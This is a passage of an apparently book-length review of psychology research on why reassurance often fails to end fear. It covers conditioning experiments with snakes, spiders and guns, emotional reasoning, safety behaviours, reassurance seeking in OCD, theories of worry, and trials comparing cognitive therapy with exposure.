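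Luck and Lipp report that when a picture stays on the screen for several seconds, people often sweat in response to it twice. The early response comes within about four seconds and has more to do with noticing the picture, while the late one has more to do with waiting for the shock. Hugdahl and Öhman's result concerns the early response. In the late response, however, people kept reacting more to the shock shape whether or not they had heard the announcement, and nobody reacted more to the shock animal, even without the announcement. Judged by the late response, fear of the animals was no more persistent than fear of the shapes.

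In a 1978 experiment, Hugdahl warned some people that a shock might follow the snake or the spider, but never gave them one. Their early response also continued after they were told there would be no shocks. This does not fit the idea that such fears persist despite reassurance because people learn them from experience, since words alone had created this fear.

Several later experiments supported Hugdahl and Öhman. In 1993, Joaquim Soares and Arne Öhman found that extra sweating at pictures of snakes and spiders persisted in a weaker form after people were told they were safe, even when each picture appeared for only three hundredths of a second before another image covered it. In 1986, however, Edwin Cook, Robert Hodes and Peter Lang had found that fear of snakes and spiders faded after such an announcement just as other fears did. In 2016, Luck and Lipp listed eight studies of the question,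 most of which had found that the fear persisted.

Nearly all of these studies showed snakes and spiders to one group of people and shapes or flowers to another. Looking at snakes and spiders for a whole session may make people more anxious in general, and anxious people may learn a stronger reaction or take longer to lose it. If so, fear of these animals would seem to resist reassurance even if no mechanism in the brain protected it. The groups might also have differed in how much they trusted the experimenter.

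Researchers can avoid these problems by showing every person both kinds of picture. Each person's mood and trust in the experimenter are then the same for the snake as for the flower, so if the announcement affects the response to only one, the pictures must be the cause. *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?* (Luck, Patterson and Lipp, 2020) reports three experiments with this design. In the first, fear of guns pointed at the viewer did not resist the announcement. The second gave some evidence, though not conclusive, that fear of snakes and spiders did. The third compared guns directly with snakes and spiders and gave strong evidence that the announcement reduced both fears, with no difference between them.

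Luck and Lipp described two similar experiments in 2016, probably in early accounts of the first two. In one, volunteers saw pointed guns and pointed hairdryers, and the announcement removed the extra sweating in response to both. In the other, they saw a snake, a spider, a bird and a fish. On the first showing after the announcement, they still sweated more at a snake or spider that had signalled a possible shock, but not at a bird or fish that had done so.

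Luck and colleagues conclude that people learn from their culture to link snakes and spiders with danger, as they do with guns. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) had already cited earlier work by Hugdahl and Johnsen on pointed guns as evidence that ancient threats have no special status. Richard McNally's 1981 experiment also counts against a special status. He told people who had learned to expect a shock after a snake that the shock would now come only after a spider, and their sweating switched from the snake to the spider.

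Researchers have also studied whether fear of snakes and spiders takes longer to fade than other fears when people aren't told they are safe. Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in 2018 and found that only about a third supported the idea. According to a paper quoted in Sotala's (2020) *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, most of the positive results came from a single laboratory. But the review could have missed a modest effect because, as Del Giudice explains in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, it counted an experiment as support only if the crucial test was statistically significant, and small experiments often miss a real difference.

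The paper that Sotala quotes suggests that snakes and spiders catch people's attention without any learning, but that people learn to fear them in the same way as anything else. This would help explain why phobias so often concern snakes and spiders, and so rarely electrical sockets, without assuming that the fear is immune to reason. The evidence now leans towards this view, but the second experiment by Luck and colleagues was inconclusive, so a small difference is still possible.

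### Sweating, blinking and disliking

Most of the experiments on snakes and spiders measured only sweating, and other measures can give different results. *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression of associative fear* (Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, 2012) recorded sweating, blinking at a sudden noise, and how strongly people expected a shock. Volunteers saw two shapes, one usually followed by a shock. The next day, with the shock electrode still attached, the experimenters told half of them that this shape would no longer be followed by a shock.

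On the next showing, the volunteers who had heard the news neither expected a shock more after that shape nor sweated more at it, but they still blinked harder at a noise during it. Their blinking returned to normal by the third showing, while people who had heard nothing kept blinking harder for about eleven showings. For a short time, volunteers who no longer expected a shock still reacted as if one might come. When the experimenters later gave everyone a shock without warning, both groups blinked harder at the noise again, although the volunteers who had heard the news still did not expect a shock after the shape.

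In one of their 2015 experiments, Luck and Lipp made an announcement and also removed the electrode, and the difference in blinking was gone when they first measured it. But they did not sound a noise until the second showing, so they could have missed a reaction as brief as the one Sevenster's team found.

Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, tested whether removing the shock electrode reduces fear more than reassurance alone. They divided 120 students into three groups. One was told nothing, another was told there would be no more shocks, and the third was told the same and had the electrode removed. The reassured students immediately sweated less, whether or not the electrode was still attached. Blinking took longer to settle, staying above its final level for five showings in the group told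 nothing, three in the group that was only reassured, and two in the group whose electrode was removed.

When the students came back the next day, the researchers first showed them the faces without attaching the electrode, so no shock was possible. In all three groups, the students blinked slightly harder during the face that had come with shocks, but they did not sweat more. They began to sweat more during that face only when the researchers put the electrode back on. Wendt and colleagues think this suggests that blinking partly reflects a process that does not depend on reasoning. They note that timing could also explain the difference, because the noise that makes people blink comes late in each showing, close to when a shock would once have arrived, whereas sweating begins when the picture appears.

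Dislike seems to persist after reassurance even more than blinking does. In Luck and Lipp's 2015 experiments, volunteers repeatedly rated how pleasant they found two neutral faces, one of which was paired with a shock. After the announcement, their sweating and blinking no longer differed between the faces, but they still found the shock face less pleasant, as did people who had heard no announcement. To check whether volunteers were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Luck and Lipp described the procedure to other people and asked them to guess the results. These people guessed that the bodily reactions would stay and the dislike would fade, the opposite of what happened.

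*An investigation into the effects*, a 2016 thesis from Curtin University in Australia, reports that a general drop in arousal did not account for the difference. Such a drop was another possible explanation, because people may relax once the threat has gone, and bodily measures may detect this more than ratings do. Wendt and colleagues are more cautious about dislike, because their ratings were inconclusive about whether the announcement had an effect.

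Other kinds of information can change how much people like a signal. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned that the man whose face had come with shocks was raising money for a homeless shelter, and immediately disliked his face less. In an earlier study, people who had learned to fear pictures of snakes sweated less at the pictures and liked them more after silently repeating sentences about a pretty snake lying in the sun. Learning that the shocks have stopped gives a volunteer no new reason to like the face, just as learning that the spider is harmless gives the woman no new reason to like it.

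Luck and Lipp cite evidence that people who still dislike a signal after their fear has faded are more likely to become afraid of it again. Persistent dislike may therefore matter, even though a person can dislike something without fearing it.

### What reassurance does for patients

People with anxiety disorders might respond to reassurance differently from students. *Enhancing effects of contingency instructions on fear acquisition and extinction* (Duits, Richter and colleagues, 2017), the first study to test this, compared 104 patients with 93 healthy people. The researchers told both groups which picture a shock would follow and later that the shocks were over. The patients' startle responses then fell more than the healthy volunteers' did. The patients learned the fear and were told they were safe in the same session, so the study is weak evidence about older fears.

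In *Timing Matters* (2026), Lipp, Merz and colleagues tested 120 patients with anxiety disorders, none of whom was having psychotherapy, and 120 healthy people in an experiment spread over three days. (This is Annalisa Lipp of Bochum, not the Lipp who works with Luck.) The average age in both groups was about 25.

On day 1, the volunteers saw a picture of an office with a lamp that shone either blue or yellow. A shock to the shin, unpleasant but not painful, followed one colour on five of its eight showings and never followed the other. On day 2, the lamps appeared in a room with a shelf, and there were no shocks. On day 3, they appeared in the office, in the room with the shelf and in a conference room the volunteers had not seen before, again without shocks. Everyone wore the shock electrodes on all three days.

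The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. They told one group before the day 2 session that there would be no shocks that day. They told another after that session that there would be none the next day. A third group heard both announcements, and the fourth heard neither.

On day 2, volunteers told there would be no shocks sweated less at both lamps, especially in the first half of the session. The announcement did not significantly change how much more they sweated at the shock lamp than at the safe one, although an analysis of each showing suggested that this difference disappeared sooner in people who had heard it. Reassurance helped the patients too, but less at first. Reassured patients sweated more than reassured healthy people in the first half of the session and about the same amount in the second.

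The patients' stated expectations did not follow the same pattern. On day 2, patients who had heard the announcement rated the shock lamp higher than patients who had not, even though they sweated less. The wording of the question may explain this. It asked whether they thought the picture was "paired with an electrical stimulation", and some of them may have answered about what they had learned the day before.

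The announcements had clearer effects on day 3, when the researchers tested whether people would remember that the lamp was safe. After the first test, everyone received four shocks without warning while looking at a black screen, and the test began again. The table shows when people in each group sweated significantly more at the shock lamp than at the safe lamp.

| When people heard there would be no shocks | Before the surprise shocks on day 3 | After the surprise shocks |
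|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | In the office |
| Before the day 2 session | Yes | In the room with the shelf and the conference room |
| After the day 2 session | No | In the room with the shelf |
| Before and after the day 2 session | No | In the office |

An announcement made only before the day 2 session did not reduce people's reactions a day later. An announcement after the session did, and it helped patients as much as healthy people. Lipp and colleagues think that safety information works best soon after people have seen that nothing bad happens, when the new memory is still forming. They suggest that therapists could try giving patients similar information after the patients have faced what they fear, for example that most European spiders are harmless.

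A simpler possibility is that each announcement worked on the day it concerned, without strengthening any memory. People who heard the later announcement knew there would be no shocks on day 3, while people who heard only the earlier one had been told about day 2. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the day 3 announcement just before the day 3 session and see whether it works equally well.

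The results after the surprise shocks are harder to interpret. Those shocks also showed two of the groups that the announcement had been false. The group that heard both announcements then reacted much like the group that heard neither. The group that heard only the earlier announcement reacted in the two rooms where it had never received a shock with a lamp. With four groups, three rooms and several measures, some of these differences may be due to chance.

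### From a shock on the shin to a spider on the wall

An experimenter who controls the shocks can promise that there will be none, and can take off the electrode to prove it. Nobody can promise a nervous flyer that a plane will never crash, or permanently rid a house of spiders. Lipp and colleagues recognise that this certainty is unlike ordinary life, and Luck and Lipp think it may partly explain why the announcements work so well. Telling people that shocks will be rarer, rather than absent, would be a fairer comparison with therapy.

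Volunteers also learn these laboratory fears in a few minutes and lose them within a day or two, while the woman with the spider may have been afraid since childhood. Even when the pictures showed spiders, the experimenters announced only that the shocks had ended, which would hardly make someone with a spider phobia less afraid of a live spider.

The announcement gives volunteers a new belief, so the experiments show how quickly fear follows a change of mind. The woman has believed for years that house spiders are harmless. If fear always followed belief as quickly as sweating usually does in these experiments, she would have stopped being afraid long ago.

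Some volunteers don't believe the announcement, and a few who keep expecting a shock can make it look ineffective. In a 1980 experiment, Fuhrer and Baer told everybody that the shocks had ended, then separated those who said they no longer expected a shock from those who still did. During the first three showings, the first group still sweated more at the shock signal. This looks like recalcitrant fear, but the difference soon vanished, and the experiment had no comparison group that was told nothing. Mertens and colleagues point out that none of the studies they review systematically investigated how much believing the instructions matters.

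The reassurance in these experiments concerns only how likely a shock is, but telling people that they can cope also seems to help. In a study by Armin Zlomuzica and colleagues (2015), the researchers falsely told some volunteers that they were among the top 1 per cent of people at handling stress. These volunteers' sweating and dislike of the shock signal faded faster than other people's, and they kept this advantage after the researchers admitted that the feedback was false. For someone who mainly dreads her own panic, being told that she can cope may be more useful than any fact about spiders.

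### Which predictions hold up

The single-process account predicts that a learned reaction will end when a person stops expecting harm, and sweating mostly follows this pattern. One experiment supports the account particularly well. Volunteers saw a coloured square followed by a loud noise until they reacted to the square, then saw the square without the noise until the reaction faded. The experimenters then interrupted the session and told some of the volunteers that a technical fault had prevented the noises. These volunteers began to sweat more at the square again, although only their explanation for the silence had changed.

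Blinking fits this account less well. Sevenster's volunteers blinked harder during a signal after they had stopped expecting it to bring a shock, and Wendt's did so with no electrode attached. Perruchet's volunteers also blinked more as their expectation of a puff of gas fell. Mertens and colleagues answer that the startle response may depend on a quick judgement of what is about to happen, while dislike of the signal may depend on a judgement about its whole history. A single process could then produce different reactions. But unless researchers can measure the quick judgement separately, this answer would fit almost any result.

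Even so, Mertens and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence they review favours a single process. Their best argument is that instructions can change automatic defences, which strict versions of dual-process theory rule out. In one study, people offered 50 dollars for controlling their emotions weakened their startle responses when asked to. In another, people who were told that the shock and safe signals had swapped places began to blink harder at the new shock signal. Milder versions of the theory, in which words and automatic learning both influence the body, can explain these results and also why blinking sometimes takes longer to settle.

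LeDoux and Pine expect reassurance to calm feelings more than bodily reactions. The startle results partly support this, but in most of these experiments sweating fell quickly and dislike persisted. They could reply that disliking a face is not the same as feeling afraid of it. Few of the experiments asked volunteers how afraid they felt, so they leave this part of the theory largely untested.

How philosophers interpret these results depends largely on which reaction they count as the fear. Nussbaum does not think an emotion requires any particular bodily change, so a judgementalist can dismiss a few strong blinks as a reflex that outlasts the fear. A perceptualist can say that a face that was paired with shocks still seems bad to people who know it is safe. But most of these laboratory fears go away when people get new information, much as the student's fear about her exam did, so the comparison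 with the Müller-Lyer illusion looks weak for those fears. The perceptualist's best answer is that a spider looks dangerous, whereas a blue lamp never did.

Brewin's idea that reassurance adds a new memory without changing the old one fits the later results. Students who heard that the shocks were over were calmer that day, but most of their reactions came back the next day as strongly as other students'. In Bochum, the early announcement had stopped helping by day 3. Arash Javanbakht and colleagues (2017) also found that the benefit disappeared unless they repeated the announcement just before the later test. Brewin could say that the repetition brought the reassuring memory back to mind, but a single-process theorist could say that people had no reason to assume the earlier announcement still held.

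## Why reassurance often fails in anxiety disorders

In the laboratory, an experimenter can often end a learned fear simply by telling the person that the danger has passed. People with anxiety disorders have usually heard similar reassurance for years but remain afraid. For example, a woman with panic disorder fears that she will faint in a crowded shop. Her doctor tells her, correctly, that panic tends to raise blood pressure and that people hardly ever faint from it. She feels relieved during the appointment, but her terror returns when she is next at the checkout.

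Several processes can stop a correct argument from helping someone like her, but whether they also explain recalcitrant fear depends on what she believes at the checkout.

### Patients who agree with their fear

If the woman believes that she is about to faint, her fear fits her judgement and the doctor has not persuaded her. If she is afraid but still thinks that she won't faint, the doctor is arguing for something she already believes, and her fear is recalcitrant.

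Fear conflicts most clearly with judgement in specific phobias and in some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The conflict is less clear in other disorders. People with generalised anxiety disorder mostly worry about things that could happen. People with illness anxiety, a persistent fear of having a serious disease, are often unsure that their doctors are right, and many people with social anxiety disorder think that others look down on them. In panic disorder, a patient may agree in the clinic that an attack will not kill her, but believe during one that it will.

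Under DSM-5, clinicians record how much insight a patient with OCD has. Patients with "good or fair" insight think their obsessive beliefs are definitely or probably untrue, or that they may or may not be true. Patients with poor insight think the beliefs are probably true, and a small minority of patients are completely convinced of them. In 1995, Edna Foa, Michael Kozak and colleagues reported on patients who feared a particular disaster if they skipped their rituals. About 40 per cent were certain or mostly certain that it would not happen, 30 per cent were unsure, and 30 per cent thought that it would. So perhaps two in five had a recalcitrant fear. Someone who is unsure can have "fair" insight, but has no firm judgement for the fear to conflict with.

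### Taking anxiety as evidence of danger

The woman at the checkout has a fact from her doctor and a strong feeling that something terrible is about to happen. If she treats the feeling as evidence, she is using what psychologists call emotional reasoning.

Arnoud Arntz, Michael Rauner and Marcel van den Hout tested for this in 1995. They gave short scripts to 162 patients with spider phobia, panic disorder, social phobia or another anxiety disorder, and to 24 people without one. In one script, the reader is in a packed department-store lift and finds it harder to breathe. The script had four endings. Either the lift stuck and two people fainted, or nothing dangerous happened. In each case, the reader either became very anxious or smiled because an attractive passenger had fallen into their arms.

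Everyone rated how dangerous each version was. The patients rated a version as more dangerous when its ending mentioned anxiety, even in scripts that had nothing to do with their own disorder. Mentioning anxiety made no significant difference to the other participants' ratings.

Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz (2015), in *Omdat het zo voelt* ("Because it feels that way"), compare inferring danger from anxiety to deciding that anything with a tail must be a dog. But anxiety can be good evidence of danger if a person seldom feels it when safe. Suppose a calm man feels anxious in 80 per cent of dangerous situations and 2 per cent of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, his anxiety should multiply the odds of danger by 40. If a patient feels anxious in 95 per cent of dangerous situations and 60 per cent of safe ones, her anxiety should multiply the odds by only about 1.6. She has much better reason than he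 does to ignore the feeling, yet Arntz's patients gave it more weight.

Later results are mixed. Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?*, found only nine studies, the latest from 2016. In one, 15 Vietnam veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder inferred danger from anxiety, while 15 without it did not. In others, people who were very afraid of contamination or vomiting inferred a risk of illness from disgust. But David Berle and Michelle Moulds found no difference between young people with many anxiety symptoms and those with few, although only one of their seven scenarios concerned anxiety. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe a study in which healthy people also inferred danger from anxiety when the situation was safe.

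The scripts are also a weak test because a reader may take "suddenly you become very anxious" as a hint that something in the lift is wrong. Nobody in these studies had to be anxious while answering. The Amsterdam betting experiments, in which fearful women's estimates of what a spider would do rose with their fear, are closer to real life.

If emotional reasoning keeps anxiety going, it should decline as patients recover. In *Does emotional reasoning change during cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety?*, Berle, Moulds and colleagues tested 36 patients before treatment and 25 of them again after up to 12 sessions. The patients' anxiety and depression had fallen, but only one of six measures of emotional reasoning had changed significantly, the one about how incompetent a situation made them seem. This result doesn't fit the theory well, though the study had no untreated group and so can't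 show what caused the improvement.

Lommen's team tried to change the reasoning directly. They had 58 people who were afraid of spiders complete 60 short scenarios on a computer. Half received feedback teaching them that facts, not feelings, predicted how a scenario ended. Afterwards, this group relied less on feelings and judged a spider less dangerous, but was no more willing to approach one.

Emotional reasoning therefore explains how a patient can stop judging a feared thing sensibly when she is near it. It explains much less about the woman with the house spider, who feels afraid but does not conclude that the spider is dangerous.

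### Crediting the precaution

When the woman at the checkout feels her legs go weak, she grips her trolley and tenses her muscles. She doesn't faint, but she concludes that she had a narrow escape and that gripping the trolley prevented it. Because of these precautions, which psychologists call safety behaviours, she doesn't learn that panic does not make her faint.

In *An experimental investigation of the role of safety-seeking behaviours*, Salkovskis, Clark and colleagues (1999) studied 18 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places, such as crowded shops, where it would be hard to escape or get help. Each patient first spent five minutes in a place that frightened them, rating their anxiety and how strongly they believed the disaster they feared would happen.

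The therapists then told all 18 that there was "absolutely no chance whatsoever" of this disaster during panic, but that being told so was not enough. Every patient went into a frightening situation for 15 minutes. The therapists let nine take their usual precautions and told them their anxiety would fade as they got used to the place, as people get used to cold water. The other nine tried to drop their precautions to find out whether the disaster would then happen.

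Both groups were about equally anxious during the 15 minutes. When they repeated the five-minute test within two days, the patients who had dropped their precautions believed much less in the disaster they feared, and their anxiety no longer rose in the situation. The others had hardly changed, although they had heard the same firm reassurance and spent just as long in the situation.

The groups were very small, and they differed both in what the therapists told them and in what they did. Salkovskis and colleagues suspected that both differences mattered. *Belief disconfirmation versus habituation approaches to situational exposure in panic disorder*, a 2007 pilot study with 16 patients, also found a large advantage for testing beliefs without precautions, but it too changed both things at once.

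Larger collections of evidence are less clear. *The use of safety-seeking behavior in exposure-based treatments* (2016) combines 20 studies. People who dropped their precautions during exposure ended up 0.31 standard deviations less afraid than people who behaved as usual, but chance could explain the difference. Adding precautions made no significant difference either. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) also conclude that precautions do not necessarily interfere with exposure, and discuss the argument that precautions make exposure easier to tolerate.

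Learning theory can explain the effect without assuming that the patient has any beliefs about her trolley. In Rescorla and Wagner's formula, people learn when an outcome differs from what all the signals present led them to expect. Suppose the shop raises the woman's expectation of disaster by 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pills in her handbag lower it by 0.8. She then expects no disaster and none happens, so she learns nothing and the shop remains as alarming as before. If each visit corrects a tenth of the error, one uneventful trip without the pills lowers the shop's figure to 0.72.

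Researchers call this effect protection from extinction. Thurston and Cassaday (2022), in *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns*, describe laboratory evidence for it but call the evidence from therapy mixed. However, *Images of social support reminders, but not learned safety signals* (2025) reports that reminders of supportive people seem to help a learned fear fade.

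Taking a precaution may also cause alarm. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012), in *Behavior as information*, argue that anxious patients take their own safety behaviour as a sign of danger even when the situation is safe. For example, a man who always sits next to the exit may conclude from this that he must be in danger.

Recent studies support parts of this account. *The road not taken* (2026) describes how people who avoid bad outcomes can keep a false impression, although nobody has yet repeated the result with things that people fear. *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders* (2026) followed patients through their daily lives and found that feeling persecuted predicted more precautions later, and that precautions predicted more ideas of persecution. These patients did not have an anxiety disorder, and many probably believed in the threat.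 *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025), which studied panic disorder with agoraphobia, gave less support to the idea that people learn from surprise. The gap between the fear that patients expected and the fear that they felt made no difference to how well treatment worked, and only a change in expected fear over time was associated with the outcome. But that gap measures surprise about fear, not about whether a disaster happens.

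The woman with the spider has no false belief about its bite that her precautions could preserve. But if she thinks she would be overwhelmed by fear with the spider on her hand, calling the neighbour every time prevents her from finding out whether she would. This preserves her fear of that feeling, which facts about spiders don't address.

### Doubts that return

People with OCD often ask for reassurance as a precaution. A man on his way to work doubts that he turned off the gas, so he phones his wife, who checks and tells him it's off. By the time he reaches his office, he is wondering whether she checked properly.

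Some psychologists explain this by intolerance of uncertainty, a difficulty bearing a lack of information. His wife's answer might lower the chance that the gas is on from one in a thousand to one in a million, but not to zero. On the single-process account, such a small chance frightens him because an explosion would be so terrible. If he is intolerant of uncertainty, the doubt itself also distresses him, and doubt about things that matter far less may distress him in much the same way.

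*Reassuringly calm* (2015) compares 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people, who described what usually happened when they asked for reassurance. Both patient groups felt relief at first, but their discomfort and urge to ask again then returned. Healthy people reported no significant return. Patients who sought more reassurance reported a stronger return. However, they were relying on memory, and the study cannot show whether asking made their doubts worse or stronger doubts made them ask more often.

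The relief helps to explain why the man keeps asking. Rituals reduce anxiety in the short term. In a 1972 experiment that Salkovskis (1999) describes in *Understanding and treating obsessive compulsive disorder*, people who feared contamination touched something they thought was contaminated, and washing then made them less anxious. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (2020) adds that a person who gives reassurance takes on some of the responsibility for preventing harm. The man may therefore feel better after the call even if he already thought the gas was off.

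Checking can also create doubt. In 2003, Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. Their memory of the last check was as accurate as a comparison group's, but it was less vivid and they trusted it less. A person with OCD can thus remember correctly that the gas is off but trust that memory less each time he checks.

Causier and Salkovskis (2025), in *Fighting OCD together*, asked 36 people with OCD to imagine seeking and receiving both reassurance and emotional support. Participants expected a weaker urge to ask for reassurance after support, and rated support as more helpful for managing their emotions. Because the conversations were imagined, the experiment cannot show how long the benefit would last. If real conversations have the same effect, the man's wife might do better to acknowledge how hard the doubt is than to check the stove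 again.

People with health anxiety seek reassurance in much the same way. *Illness anxiety disorder* (2025) cites patients who wanted certainty and, despite earlier doctors' reassurance, saw another doctor when their symptoms persisted. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017) reports that fewer people with health anxiety than with OCD sought emotional support. Many patients with health anxiety have not decided that they are healthy, so their fear does not clearly conflict with their judgement. The man with the gas stove is a better example of recalcitrant fear if he would bet heavily that the gas is off.

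Experiments have not settled how much intolerance of uncertainty matters. When shocks stop in a conditioning experiment, volunteers cannot be sure that they have stopped for good. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jayne Morriss and colleagues found that learned fear faded less well in people who were more intolerant of uncertainty. Steggles, Biagi and colleagues tested 101 people over two days and found no consistent link (*Investigating the relationship between intolerance of uncertainty and threat extinction learning*, 2026). But learned fear did not fade as expected in their experiment, so the result is weak evidence against a link.

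Another way to study the problem is to measure how much people value information they cannot use. This information does not help them avoid harm, but it might appeal to someone who cannot bear doubt. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025) reports that people with more bodily symptoms of anxiety valued such information more, and that people with more negative feelings valued it less. If that is right, only some kinds of anxiety involve a need to know.

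### Worry as a kind of reasoning

Following a reassuring argument requires an anxious person to think the matter through. People with generalised anxiety disorder already do this for hours a day, and the thinking is part of the problem. For example, a mother might worry that her son's cough is pneumonia. If her husband points out that the boy has no fever, she wonders whether the thermometer is faulty, and then what would happen if she lost her job while her son was ill.

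The American psychologist Thomas Borkovec thought that worry was a way of avoiding fear. People worry mainly in words, and he argued that words disturb the body less than mental pictures do. By talking to herself about pneumonia, the mother avoids a vivid picture of her son in hospital and the jolt of fear it would bring. The slight relief encourages her to keep worrying, and because she never faces the picture, it remains as frightening as before.

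In 1990, Borkovec and Senqi Hu tested part of Borkovec's theory of worry with people who were afraid of public speaking. Before picturing themselves giving a speech, some worried, some thought about something neutral and some thought about something relaxing. The worriers showed the weakest heart response to the scene but reported more fear than the others. The weaker heart response supports the theory, but the greater reported fear is a problem for the idea that worry spares people distress.

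In 2011, Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera proposed a rival theory, the contrast avoidance model. They pointed out that worry makes people feel bad, and argued that worriers avoid a sudden change from feeling fine to feeling terrible. Suppose the mother's distress is 20 out of 100 when she is calm and would reach 80 if the doctor phoned with bad news. If she has worried herself up to 65, the same call raises it by 15 points instead of 60. Borkovec's theory suggests that worry should make the bad moment itself milder, whereas on Newman and Llera's the moment may be just as bad but comes as less of a shock.

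In a 2010 experiment, Llera and Newman had about 70 people, roughly half of them with generalised anxiety disorder, worry, relax or think neutral thoughts before watching film clips. Worry raised negative feelings before the clips began, both in people with the disorder and in those without it. People who had worried then reacted less to a frightening clip, which both theories predict, but the distress beforehand fits the contrast avoidance model better. However, a film clip is a mild shock, and the experiment cannot show that people worry in everyday life to avoid emotional contrasts.

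The two theories suggest different reasons why argument fails. If Borkovec is right, the husband's argument keeps the mother thinking in words and away from the picture she fears. If Newman and Llera are right, calm leaves her exposed to a bigger shock, so an argument that calms her is unwelcome and may start her worrying again.

Worriers can believe that worrying keeps them safe. In 2020, Lucas LaFreniere and Newman reported that 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder wrote down their worries for ten days and later checked what had happened. About 91 per cent of the predictions they could check did not come true. Someone who believes that worrying prevents disaster can take that figure as proof that worrying works. *Do metacognitions contribute to pathological health anxiety?* (2025) suggests that believing that thinking the worst about a symptom protects against serious disease may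 lead people to seek safety more, for example by seeing doctors.

Graham Davey and his colleagues have studied how people decide when to stop. In one of their experiments, described in a 2021 review by Gangemi and colleagues, people checked a text for errors. Those in a bad mood who asked themselves whether they had done as much as they could kept checking longer than those who asked whether they felt like continuing. Similarly, a worrier who won't stop until she has considered everything may take her unease as a sign that she hasn't finished. The effect disappeared in easier tasks that were more like the compulsive checking in OCD, so it may apply better to worry, which has no obvious end.

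The mother's judgement may conflict more with her worrying than with her fear. She can agree that another hour of worrying will do him no good and still do it.

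## What changes the fear: argument, experience and memory

Suppose the woman who is afraid of fainting in shops goes to a therapist. Her doctor's reassurance has never lasted beyond the appointment. The therapist can help her examine the thought that she will faint, go to the shop with her to see whether she faints, or work on the memories that come back when her legs go weak. Knowing which of these ends the fear would help other patients and might show what had kept it going.

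### Examining a thought and testing it

Cognitive restructuring is the part of therapy closest to argument, although good therapists question the patient more often than they contradict her. Many use a thought record, a sheet on which the patient writes what happened, how she felt, what she thought, the evidence for and against that thought, and a more balanced one. The woman might write "I'm going to faint", note that she has panicked in shops for years without fainting, and end with "Panic makes me feel faint, but I don't faint".

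A therapist can ask whether a thought is helpful as well as whether it is true. Moorey (2023), in *Three ways to change your mind*, recalls Beck's example of a tightrope walker who thinks that she will die if she falls. She is right, but the thought will not help her across. A therapist may also ask what the patient would say to a friend with the same worry. Such questions seem better suited to recalcitrant fear than a review of the evidence, because the woman with the spider already thinks "It's only a house spider", and her thought record would end with the same thought.

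In a behavioural experiment, the patient makes a prediction and then does something that could prove it wrong. *Driving cognitive change* (Warnock-Parkes, Thew and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who was 60 per cent sure of collapsing in a supermarket without a trolley to hold or a place to sit down. The patient went there with the therapist, took a basket and walked down the middle of the aisle, where there was nothing to lean on. The patient felt uncomfortable, but the feeling passed and they did not faint. Their belief that they would collapse fell to 20 per cent.

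In other experiments, patients discover the effects of their own habits. Some people who fear going mad during a panic attack stare at an object to check that the world still looks real. But a fixed stare makes almost any object look flat and slightly unreal, so the check produces the unreality they fear. Trying it deliberately with a therapist can show them this.

Exposure therapy can look much like a behavioural experiment from outside. In its older form, the therapist and patient ranked situations from the mildest to the worst, and the patient stayed in each one until the anxiety subsided. The therapist recorded how anxious she was, whereas in a behavioural experiment the therapist records whether she fainted as she had predicted. The experiment also needs no ranking, because the therapist chooses whichever shop will best test the prediction.

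### How the treatments compare

Ougrin (2011), in *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders*, combined 20 randomised trials with 1,308 patients. He found no significant difference between the two treatments for panic disorder, OCD or post-traumatic stress disorder, but cognitive therapy did better for social anxiety disorder. Ebrahim and Bance (2012), in *Correcting and interpreting the effect of cognitive therapy versus exposure*, then showed that he had used the wrong kind of statistic to combine some of the results. They calculated that cognitive therapy left people with social anxiety 0.66 standard deviations better off than exposure did (confidence interval 0.14 to 1.19). For post-traumatic stress disorder, the difference was 0.13 at the end of treatment and 0.05 later, and chance could explain both.

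Results differed a good deal between the trials behind these averages. In a 1994 panic trial by David Clark and colleagues, 90 per cent of patients who had cognitive therapy were free of panic attacks at the end, compared with 50 per cent in the group that Ougrin counted as exposure. In a 2008 trial by André Marchand and colleagues, exposure did better, by 90 per cent to 79, and a year later by 82 per cent to 59. Clark had developed the cognitive treatment that his trial tested, and his group also ran two of the three trials on social anxiety. Ougrin suggests that such teams may be especially good at cognitive therapy.

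These trials also do not compare argument with experience, because Ougrin's definition of cognitive therapy allowed behavioural experiments. In one of the panic trials he included, the 2007 pilot study of safety behaviours, both groups went into frightening places. Equal results for cognitive therapy and exposure therefore do not show that argument works as well as experience.

His review also includes no trials on specific phobias, where recalcitrant fear is most common. Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined 33 trials on these phobias in 2008. Exposure worked better than placebo and other active treatments, and at the end of treatment, facing the real thing worked better than imagining it or seeing it in virtual reality. In 2001, however, Lars-Göran Öst and colleagues had found that cognitive therapy worked about as well as exposure for claustrophobia. About four in five patients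 improved clearly, whether they had one long session of exposure, five shorter ones or five sessions of cognitive therapy, compared with fewer than one in five on a waiting list. People with claustrophobia often fear that they will run out of air, a belief that a therapist can correct.

More recent pooled analyses mostly concern cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which usually combines talk with exposure. In 2025, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published an analysis of 375 trials covering many disorders. Compared with people on a waiting list or receiving ordinary care, patients with specific phobias were more than one standard deviation better off after CBT. The benefit for panic, social anxiety, generalised anxiety and OCD was between about half a standard deviation and one. Comparisons with waiting lists tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, since people who expect help soon may not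 try anything else in the meantime. An analysis of CBT as a whole also cannot show which part of it helped.

### Does challenging thoughts add anything?

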